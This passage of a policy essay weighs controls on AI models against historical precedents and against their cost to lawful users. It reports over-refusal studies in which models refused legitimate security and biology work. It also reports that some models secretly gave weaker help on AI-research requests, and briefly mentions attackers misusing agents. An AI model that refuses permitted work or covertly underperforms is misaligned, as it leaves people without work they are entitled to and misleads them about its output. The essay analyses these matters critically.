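A bank's limit on card payments works equally well whether a person or a program entered the card number, so the bank doesn't need to know which it was. The limit also doesn't become obsolete when somebody releases a better model. It is less convenient for the customer, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase saves little time, but the bank could ask for approval only on payments above, say, $50.

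These controls also make it harder to run agents in large numbers. Someone who wants 10,000 agents to post fake reviews needs many accounts, and every phone number or identity check adds to the cost. But criminals can steal or buy accounts, as they did before AI, and pay in cryptocurrency where a seller accepts it.

Controlling agents through payments has its own danger because a few companies handle most payments. Civitai cited pressure from payment processors as one reason for banning models of real people. Many people would welcome that ban, but the same companies could also pressure a lawful service, and its users would have no vote on the decision and perhaps no way to appeal it. A public rule that specified when a bank must refuse an agent's payment and allowed customers to challenge the refusal would be less arbitrary.

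Payment rules do much less against an agent that buys nothing, and the login that matters most in that case is the victim's. Kimi K3 needed no account with a shop or bank to take over AISI's simulated network, and the hacker who copied a developer's Claude installation worked from someone else's server.

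## Earlier attempts to restrict technologies that had spread

Long before AI agents, governments tried to restrict software and other technologies that spread easily, and each side of the AI debate cites different precedents. Sceptics of restriction cite encryption and file sharing, which survived years of official opposition. Advocates cite nuclear weapons, which far fewer countries have than President Kennedy feared, and human cloning, which almost nobody attempts.

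### Encryption

In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it, which they could usually get only if the product used short keys. A key is the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key, the usual export limit, has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tested a billion per second would try them all in 18 minutes, but would need about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key.

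US export rules did not stop the spread of PGP, a program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released free in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Printed books were exempt from the export rules, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program legally.

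In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls strongly but let the government listen. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release it to investigators who had legal authority. Each call carried a data field that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the call's own key. The receiving chip worked only if this field passed a 16-bit check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that because a 16-bit check has only 65,536 possible values, a user could try random fields until one passed, and investigators would then recover a useless key. Using the chip was voluntary, few people outside government bought it, and the administration soon gave up on it.

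Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the full court ruled, so the case never produced a binding appeals ruling. A developer who challenged a ban on publishing model weights could make a similar argument, but would have to explain how a file of numbers that nobody can read expresses anything.

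Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes the failure of the export rules to the ease of copying code and the growth of trade over the internet. Still, for several years the rules meant that foreigners who downloaded an American browser got the version with weak encryption, although anyone who cared enough could use PGP. Weak defaults help an intelligence agency that wants to read a lot of ordinary traffic, even if its most careful targets avoid them. No public figures show how much the agencies learned this way.

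US export rules on cryptography hurt American software companies, because foreign customers could buy stronger products elsewhere. Sophos' *Anatomy of a Logjam* (2015) adds that US companies imported cryptographic software from countries without such rules. The greater harm appeared 15 years after the government relaxed the rules. Web servers had kept support for the weak "export-grade" ciphers so that old software could still connect, and most people had forgotten about it. *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, says that almost no servers were thought to still offer them. Then researchers discovered the FREAK attack, which tricked modern browsers into using a weak key. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* found that over a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable.

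A second attack, Logjam, followed two months later. It exploited Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets a browser and a server agree on a key while others listen. Both sides share a large prime number p and a base g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The server does the same with its own secret b. Each can then calculate the remainder when g^(ab) is divided by p, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper has to work out a or b from the remainders sent, which is impractical if p is large enough. The export version limited p to 512 bits.

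*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that most of the work of breaking an export-grade key depends only on the prime p, and that 92 percent of the popular sites that still accepted such keys used one of two primes. The researchers spent a week on each prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. An attacker between the browser and the server could ask the server for the export version and relabel its reply so that the browser didn't detect the change. The flaw affected 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular. The government had chosen key lengths that only its own codebreakers were supposed to be able to break, but two decades later a university team could break them.

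People fixed the problem quickly once they knew about it, and in 2016 about 1 percent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman, according to Threatpost. But the episode supports the objection to building remote controls into AI chips, because a deliberate weakness may outlast the rule that required it and become available to people the government never intended to have it.

### File sharing

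Copy protection failed to stop people from sharing music and films, but later attempts to block the sites they used had measurable effects. The best evidence comes from Britain, where courts ordered the six largest internet providers, with 98 percent of the market, to block pirate sites in several waves. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used data from a company that tracked volunteers' browsing. Nearly everyone lost access at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the study tested whether people who had used the blocked sites heavily changed their behaviour more than light users did.

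| Sites blocked | Effect on visits to other pirate sites | Effect on visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Fell for sites that stored files, but not for torrent sites | Rose 8 percent |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Fell | Rose 7 to 12 percent |

The changes in the last column are for people who had used the blocked sites. When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the most popular pirate site, its users went to other torrent sites or used a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country. After the larger blocks, users were less likely to know of another working site they trusted. The 2013 results fit this explanation. Several of the blocked sites had listed links to films stored elsewhere, and visits to the storage sites fell even though nobody had blocked them. Visits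 to torrent sites did not fall, though they should have if people had simply become more afraid of the law.

The effects were small in absolute terms. The 2014 increase was 0.16 to 0.25 visits to paid sites a month per affected person, or about one extra visit every four to six months. Danaher and colleagues estimated that the 2014 block brought streaming services 44,000 to 60,000 more subscribers, equal to 2 or 3 percent of Netflix's British growth over a year. They followed users for only three months after each block and did not estimate what blocking cost. Their university research programme receives gifts from the American film industry, though they say the industry had no control over the work. TorrentFreak reported in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that later research also found more legal viewing after blocks, but that nobody had tested whether the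 gain lasts.

Other studies that Danaher and colleagues review fit the same pattern. Digital film revenues rose by 6.5 to 8.5 percent after the authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored the pirated files itself. Closing Kino.to, a German site that only linked to files, did not increase legal viewing, and new linking sites replaced it. A Swedish law that made it easier to take file sharers to court raised music sales by 36 percent, but sales returned to normal after six months as enforcement weakened.

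Blocking websites can also harm people who don't infringe copyright. Doctorow objected in 2011 that SOPA, an American site-blocking bill that Congress later shelved, would ban tools such as Tor because people could use them to get around the blocks. Dissidents rely on Tor to hide their locations.

A film studio profits if one pirate in twenty starts paying, so blocking piracy sites can succeed even if many people get around the blocks. Blocking many sites that host dangerous AI models might similarly move casual users to hosted models with safeguards. It would do little to stop someone who wanted a model because it lacked safeguards.

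### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. About seven had them by the end of that decade, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger, so the gap between his warning and the outcome only roughly measures what controls achieved.

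Making the material for a nuclear bomb is much harder than designing one, so secrecy does not explain the gap. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without access to secret information to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design. The material is harder because less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1 percent heavier. To separate them, a country has to pass uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, each of which separates the two only slightly.

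The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and around 6,000 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges running for a year. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than 80 percent of its money on enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and about 4 percent on the laboratory that designed the weapons.

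Inspectors can keep track of nuclear material because it is so hard to make. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. In 1992 they found from samples that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. But inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War because they had visited only the sites Iraq declared. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

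Many governments also decided that they did not need nuclear weapons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Some relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop. Sandberg thinks that political pressure did more than legal restrictions to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That pressure also had seriously harmful consequences, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and Britain justified by citing weapons that Iraq no longer had.

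### Technologies that people slowed or gave up

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that restraint is much more common than people assume. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that Grace believes safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint but says many need much more analysis.

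Some of these cases are weak evidence because few people wanted the technology. Sandberg thinks bans on human cloning have held simply because demand is very low. Grace cites an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines that lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most of those deaths were in poorer countries, so companies had less to gain from a vaccine than one might expect from the death toll. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine, but the batteries of the time also gave electric cars a short range.

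AI Impacts has examined three cases with large potential benefits. As AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes them:

- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments.
- Safety rules have made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Restrictions on nuclear power have cost some countries tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
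- Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month earlier. Ethics boards and medical norms discouraged them.

The main reason for doubt, according to the same article, is that no single company or government could have collected most of these benefits. A drug company, for example, would not have earned the value of all the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI developers can charge their customers directly, so they have a much stronger incentive to continue. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists its other examples, such as fracking and airships, only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

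Chlorofluorocarbons are the best counterexample to the claim that nobody can withdraw a technology once it has spread. Companies were making about a million tonnes a year for refrigerators and spray cans when scientists found that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all production. This was easier because a few large companies made most of the supply and could sell substitutes. When somebody broke the ban, scientists detected the emissions in air samples and traced many of them to eastern China. But making more of the chemicals required a factory, whereas a computer can copy an AI model's weights in minutes.

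### Conditions under which controls held

Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply out of sight and have strong reasons to do so. He adds that "none of the bans have been watertight". The cases suggest six conditions that help:

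- The technology needs a scarce physical input, such as enriched uranium.
- A few suppliers provide something essential. A 2006 American law stopped banks from processing payments to illegal gambling sites, and Sandberg credits it with limiting the growth of online gambling aimed at Americans.
- Outsiders can see the activity, as they can with a large enrichment plant.
- Few people want the technology, or they have a good substitute.
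- The main states agree. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle.
- Using the technology takes skill that people learn mainly through practice. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax in 1993 harmed nobody.

| Condition | Frontier training | Open-weight models | Agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
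| Scarce physical input | Yes, tens of thousands of advanced chips | Not for copying, but the largest models need costly hardware | No |
| Few suppliers | Yes, for chips and for leading models | Before release only | Not for the software, but yes for card payments |
| Visible activity | Mostly, though less so if spread over many sites | No, on a private machine | Only when the agent contacts someone else |
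| Weak demand | No | No | No |
| Agreement among states | No | No | No |
| Skill learned through practice | Yes | Some, and less as models improve | Little |

Training frontier models resembles a nuclear programme more than PGP, but published weights and agent software are much closer to PGP. Like the gambling law, a rule on agents would have its best chance of working where the activity depends on a bank. Restrictions on open weights would be most likely to work before release, while only a few developers have the weights.

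The biggest weakness in the comparison between chips and uranium is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability, while a given bomb design always needs the same amount of uranium. If the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 needed for a bomb had halved every eight months, as the compute needed for language models has, a bomb would have needed only about 400 grams after four years, and inspectors would have had to search for far smaller plants. Chips also have far more legitimate uses than highly enriched uranium does.

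Another important difference is that revenue from one AI model can fund the next, while nuclear weapons earn their owners no revenue. Maas notes that governments and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that took years to become profitable or that a single institution controlled. AI has paying customers at every stage and many competing developers, so he considers restraint less likely than in his historical cases.

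The table also cannot show how much each condition matters. Nuclear weapons met several of them at once, so nobody can tell from that case whether uranium, inspections or American pressure mattered most. People also remember famous successes and failures better than quietly cancelled projects, which Maas thinks makes restraint look rarer than it is.

Finally, how well a control must work depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A control on hacking tools that stopped half of all attacks would prevent much damage, just as a block that some people get around still earns money for film studios. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might pose a global risk, in which case even controls as successful as those on nuclear technology would not be enough.

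## What restriction costs the people who obey it

The worse the harm that a restriction might prevent, the more it can reasonably cost. Most of that cost falls on people who would never have caused the harm, and it takes several forms:

- They lose lawful uses that the rule forbids. The export order of June 2026 would have kept a Canadian accountant from using Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.
- Researchers and security staff lose more than most people, because their work looks a lot like the misuse that the rule is meant to stop.
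- Enforcement needs surveillance, since somebody has to find out who the users are or what they are asking for.
- Whoever grants permission gains power over everyone who needs it.
- Officials and filters make mistakes, and stop people whom the rule was never supposed to affect.

Developers also lose sales, which was Dean Ball's main economic complaint about the June restrictions.

### Counting the people a screen stops

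Suppose that a hosted model has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. A screen that stops 90 percent of the malicious users and wrongly bars 1 percent of the rest would stop 900 malicious users and bar 99,990 lawful ones. If half of the 900 find another tool that works as well, the screen prevents 450 people from doing harm and bars about 222 lawful users for each of them.

The screen judges 99 percent of lawful users correctly, yet more than 99 percent of the people it stops are lawful, simply because there are so many more of them. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different ratios:

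| Change to the example | Malicious users prevented | Lawful users barred | Lawful users barred per malicious user prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 99,990 | 222 |
| The screen wrongly bars 0.1 percent | 450 | 9,999 | 22 |
| 1 user in 1,000 is malicious | 4,500 | 99,900 | 22 |
| 99 percent of those stopped find a substitute | 9 | 99,990 | 11,110 |

Whether a ratio of 222 to 1 is acceptable depends on the harm. Suppose losing the model costs a lawful user $200 a year. The screen then costs lawful users $20 million, or about $44,000 for each malicious user it stops. If the malicious users are fraudsters who would each have stolen $10,000, the screen prevents only $4.5 million in theft and isn't worth having.

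Suppose instead that one malicious user in a million would use the model to start an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $1 million per malicious user, and the screen would prevent $450 million in total. Even if such people were unusually determined and the screen stopped only 50 of the 1,000, it would prevent $50 million of damage and still be worthwhile. But if the chance were one in 100 million, the screen would again save only $4.5 million. The possibility of catastrophe can justify many mistakes, but whether it does depends on a tiny probability that nobody knows how to measure.

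Lawful users can find substitutes too. If a free model does the job equally well, the screen does little to stop criminals, but it also does little harm to everyone else. Both the benefit and the harm are greatest when no other model is as good.

### How often real filters stop legitimate work

Filters are wrong far more than 1 percent of the time on work that resembles misuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three AI models refused an average of 12.2 percent of the requests, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

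Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.2 percent for other requests. Students who explained that they were authorised defenders were refused 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for those who didn't. When the researchers removed the explanation from these requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent, so the explanation itself seems to have made refusal more likely.

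The models date from 2024, so the figures don't show how often current ones refuse. It is also reasonable for a model not to rely on a user's claim of authorisation, because the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude and Codex made the same claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private program for common flaws, which could be routine maintenance or the first step of a break-in. Because the user's intent is hidden from the model, the paper proposes judging requests partly by how much they would help an attacker and how often legitimate users make them.

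*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. One hazardous task was to help produce a protein that the agent could recognise as a toxin only by examining an attached file.

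Across 16 combinations of model and harness, agents refused between 7 and 74 percent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more legitimate ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the agents were reacting to alarming words rather than to the biology. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model could examine the data.

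The researchers deliberately made these tasks hard to judge by choosing legitimate work that sounded dangerous and hiding the hazards in data files, so the results don't show how filters treat ordinary biology questions. Several of the researchers work for LatchBio, which sells software to biologists and would benefit from looser filters. Still, a regulator that certified a filter for refusing many dangerous requests might be certifying one that refused nearly everything. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) makes this criticism of refusal rates in general and recommends measuring how much legitimate access a safeguard takes away.

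Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. When Fable 5 launched, the filters blocked almost all biology questions, and a weaker model answered them instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update on 7 August reduced the number of questions sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent, mainly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

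Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests. If so, most of the people the old one had blocked since June had asked nothing dangerous. The company argues that refining the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everybody, including the many users who never ask about biology. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use it for much of their work. A separate Anthropic programme gives verified life scientists looser safeguards on some of its other models.

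### People shut out in 2026

Within four days of the June suspension, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the government to reverse it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organised the letter, feared the suspension would set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Others expected developers to remove abilities that defenders rely on, to avoid being punished for them.

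William Wright, who runs a security company and did not sign, said that cutting off access so abruptly would cause huge logistical problems for partners in critical industries (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*). These predictions come from people with a professional stake in the tools and don't show how many flaws went unfixed during the 18 days.

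One of Anthropic's own restrictions provides better evidence. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American companies for defensive work, but not to independent researchers or to companies in China and Russia. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the software flaws that these groups disclosed. Companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese and Russian companies without it. Huawei and Lenovo were among the excluded companies and sell worldwide, so people outside China may also be using products with flaws that Mythos Preview could have found.

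Independent researchers earn money by reporting flaws to software companies. Those who had worked only on the products of companies with access to Mythos Preview reported 57 percent fewer flaws in them after the launch, because they were now competing with staff who had a better model. They turned to other companies' software and reported about two and a half times as many flaws there as before. Their exclusion pushed them away from the products they usually worked on, though it may have improved the security of products that Mythos Preview had not examined.

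Mosk's figures are limited because Anthropic chose which companies got access, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules. Customers also have to install a fix before a published flaw is repaired on their computers. But the increase is large enough to suggest that defenders without access to a frontier model are at a real disadvantage.

There is less evidence about universities. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. Universities have long relied on an exemption for basic and applied research, which lets foreign students and staff take part. In March 2026, three months before the Fable order, Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) warned that the government might be narrowing this exemption for projects or collaborators it considered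 risky. A rule that let only Americans use the best model would divide many laboratories. The June order ended too soon to have much effect on published research.

### Checking users, and the power to refuse them

A filter makes fewer mistakes if it has information about who is asking. A hospital toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question, but only the toxicologist can produce a hospital contract. Reducing these mistakes therefore tends to increase another burden on lawful specialists, who all have to hand over proof of identity and employment for somebody to store. Verification also favours people with a recognised employer over students, amateurs and independent researchers.

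Restrictions by nationality add another check, which burdens Americans too. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of users. A business that had only bought a chatbot subscription might have to check its employees' citizenship.

Whoever runs the checks can also use them for other purposes. Anthropic brought in a security researcher to help it judge the Amazon report. The researcher had helped create the Defense Department's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Axios reported that the administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat". The researcher's politics had no bearing on whether the filter worked, but a company that needs an official's permission may hesitate to hire an expert the official dislikes.

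Private companies can also abuse this power. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disclosed that the models would detect requests about developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic apologised after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible. It did not remove the restriction. Some of the people affected worked for Anthropic's competitors. A researcher who got poor help without knowing why could have drawn the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

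### Howard's case for openness

Jeremy Howard, the founding researcher of the non-profit group fast.ai, considers the concentration of power the most dangerous consequence of restriction. In a 2023 essay replying to a proposal for licensing frontier models, he first argues that a model, like a computer or a pen, is a general-purpose tool that nobody can guarantee to be harmless. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. The developer's employees, and anyone else with the full model, can then do far more with it than the public can.

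Howard argues that if AI is merely useful, licensing is unnecessary and does modest damage. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, the few people with full access could become more powerful than any state. They could also use the model to build a better one, so their lead would grow. Everyone who wanted power would try to steal the weights, train a rival model or get a job at the company or agency in control. Howard expects such an imbalance to end in violence or subjugation, so he thinks licensing is most dangerous if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear.

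Howard would let everyone have the full model. He argues that "most people are not Bad Guys", so far more people would use it to find and counter threats than to create them. He compares this with computer security, where experts distrust "security through obscurity", the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. Much of the internet runs on software whose code anyone can read, and many outsiders have found and fixed flaws in it. Howard would regulate dangerous uses rather than access to the model, and protect sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA.

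The security analogy is weaker than it looks. Security researchers normally keep a new flaw secret until the developer has prepared a fix, so even they think temporary secrecy can help. Openness also lets people look for flaws but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL, an open program that protected a large share of the world's websites, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. A developer can also send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. Howard's argument is therefore stronger for models that help with hacking than for models that help with biology.

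Howard's warning about unequal access has held up better. Mosk's results show how much a frontier model can do for the companies allowed to use it, and by July 2026 government officials were helping to decide which organisations got access. But the advantage has been brief so far, because open-weight models have followed within months. Howard could fairly answer that they did so because no licensing requirement stopped their developers.

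### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries about a technology so destructive that letting everyone have it would be fatal, even if very few people were malicious. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom sees no reason to credit anything but luck.

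His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be so easy to make that anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, some would have used one out of hatred, madness or greed, and no city would have been safe. Neither punishment afterwards nor the good intentions of everybody else would have helped. An open society that can survive many people with knives could not survive even a few with these bombs.

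Bostrom argues that a civilisation in this position could survive only by stopping almost every attempt before it succeeded. He imagines a system in which everyone must wear cameras and microphones around the neck, while software watches for signs of forbidden work and alerts human officers. He thinks extensive surveillance might be the least bad option if such a technology appeared and nobody could block it in some other way, but he doesn't recommend building the system now.

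The main objection is that such a system could itself ruin civilisation. A government that could see and hear everyone could crush any opposition before it formed. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that surveillance technology and a single world government could make a totalitarian regime far more durable than those of the twentieth century, which had foreign rivals and struggled to survive changes of leader. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but thinks that some black balls would be worse.

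The system would also make many mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people planned a devastating attack each year. If the system caught 99 percent of them, 10 would still succeed. If it also raised a false alarm about 1 person in 10,000, officers would investigate 800,000 innocent people every year. A more sensitive system would catch more attackers but also put more innocent people under suspicion.

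Howard sees a milder version of this problem in AI licensing. He cites the researcher Yonadav Shavit, who proposed using chips to verify large training runs but considered it ethically unacceptable to police what people do on their personal computers. Howard replies that licensing would eventually require such policing, because people could train a model together by connecting their gaming PCs. Nobody has trained a frontier model that way, so the objection applies mainly to a rule whose computing threshold keeps falling.

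Bostrom's argument does not show that any AI model is a black ball. Current hacking tools evidently are not black balls, since GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's abilities in August and civilisation has survived. A model that let a novice make a pandemic virus would be a much better candidate. Even then, a government could start by screening orders for synthetic DNA, since far fewer people order DNA than use computers. Bostrom's case for watching everyone applies only if such narrower controls fail.

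### Harm beyond what people can already do

Both sides accept that a restriction should be judged by marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. In the screening example, users who would find an equally good substitute add nothing to marginal risk, because they would do the same harm without the model. To assess marginal risk, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) asks anyone who claims that open models create a danger to describe the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence that open models add to the risk, and how easily defences could adapt.

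The two sides disagree partly because they compare open models with different things. Thierer (2024), in *R Street Submits Regulatory Comments*, compares them with books, magazines and online videos, which have long explained how to make weapons, so a model that repeats the same instructions adds little risk. Harris compares them with hosted models, and by that measure they add a good deal of risk, because someone who runs an open model privately can train it further for abuse and produce as much propaganda as the hardware allows, with no company watching or limiting the quantity.

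The right comparison also changes with time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a group had matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models. If the same combination can also match Fable's more dangerous abilities, a regulator should compare a new model with the best combination of existing models, not just with the next-best model.

Evidence on how much AI helps people make biological weapons is still limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can give substantially more help than the internet alone, but larger studies are needed. It also cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the best specialised biological AI tools, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. A sceptic of restriction can point out that a dangerous expert already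 has these tools, to which a supporter can answer that a chatbot may help people who would not know how to use them.

The sides also disagree about who should prove what. Sceptics want evidence of added harm before a government restricts anything, while supporters want evidence of safety before a developer does something irreversible. Small studies cannot satisfy either side. Suppose that access to a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure from 5 to 10 percent. In a trial with 20 people in each group, an average of one person would succeed without the model and two with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Sceptics could say that the trial found no proven risk, and supporters could say that it had not ruled out a doubling.

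Judging each model only against the last one can also hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive releases each raise the expected harm by 10 percent, none looks alarming, but together they multiply it by 2.6. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with what people could do in a fixed year, such as 2023. Sceptics can reply that refusing one model in 2026 would not bring back the risks of 2023, because the other models would still be available.

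Defenders also lose less from a restriction if another model can do the same work. The security leaders who protested in June wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also that taking them from defenders was dangerous. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said the two claims contradicted each other, according to SC Media. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, defenders could have used it instead for 18 days.

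The two claims are compatible if the Amazon technique gave attackers only abilities they could get elsewhere, while the suspension took away everything the models could do. But Fable 5's filters already blocked most of the security work it might have been best at. Among defenders, the small group trusted with Mythos 5 probably lost the most.

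## Whether licensing protects large incumbents

A restriction that costs a company money can still leave it better off if it costs competitors more. Many opponents of licensing therefore distrust AI companies that ask for it. Large firms could benefit because they can more easily afford to comply, because they help write the rules, or because a licence keeps others out of the market.

### How a licence could favour large firms

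Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it depends little on how much a company sells. Suppose that tests, audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $10 million would spend half. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) describes the same problem in privacy law, where more than 20 American states have passed their own statutes and smaller firms have fewer sales to spread the cost over. Waiting also hurts small firms more. A start-up with $12 million in the bank that spends $2 million a month would use up half its money during a 90-day review, whereas a large developer could keep selling its previous model.

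Established companies may also influence what the rules require. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and get rules that mainly benefit them, an outcome now usually called regulatory capture. Each established company gains a great deal from a rule that keeps newcomers out, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Regulators may also depend on the industry for information and experienced staff.

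Capture can happen even if no one lies about safety. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists" behind laws that banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule that also enriched the bootleggers.

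A licence can also be valuable in itself. Tom Wheeler's article for Brookings draws on his time as chair, from 2013 to 2017, of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasters originally had to serve the public in return for their licences, for example by providing a diversity of voices, but over time they persuaded the government to weaken or remove many of these duties. They kept their exclusive rights, and Wheeler says their economic power gave them political power.

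Radio frequencies are scarce because nearby stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. AI models don't interfere with each other, so a government could license every developer that met the standard. Licences would become scarce only if the government capped their number or handled applications so slowly that newcomers gave up. New York limited its taxi licences, and in 2014 buyers were paying more than $1 million for one, before competition from ride-hailing apps brought the price down. Free models could similarly reduce the value of an AI licence. Wheeler compares free models to pirate radio, recalling a station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

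### What happened under Europe's privacy law

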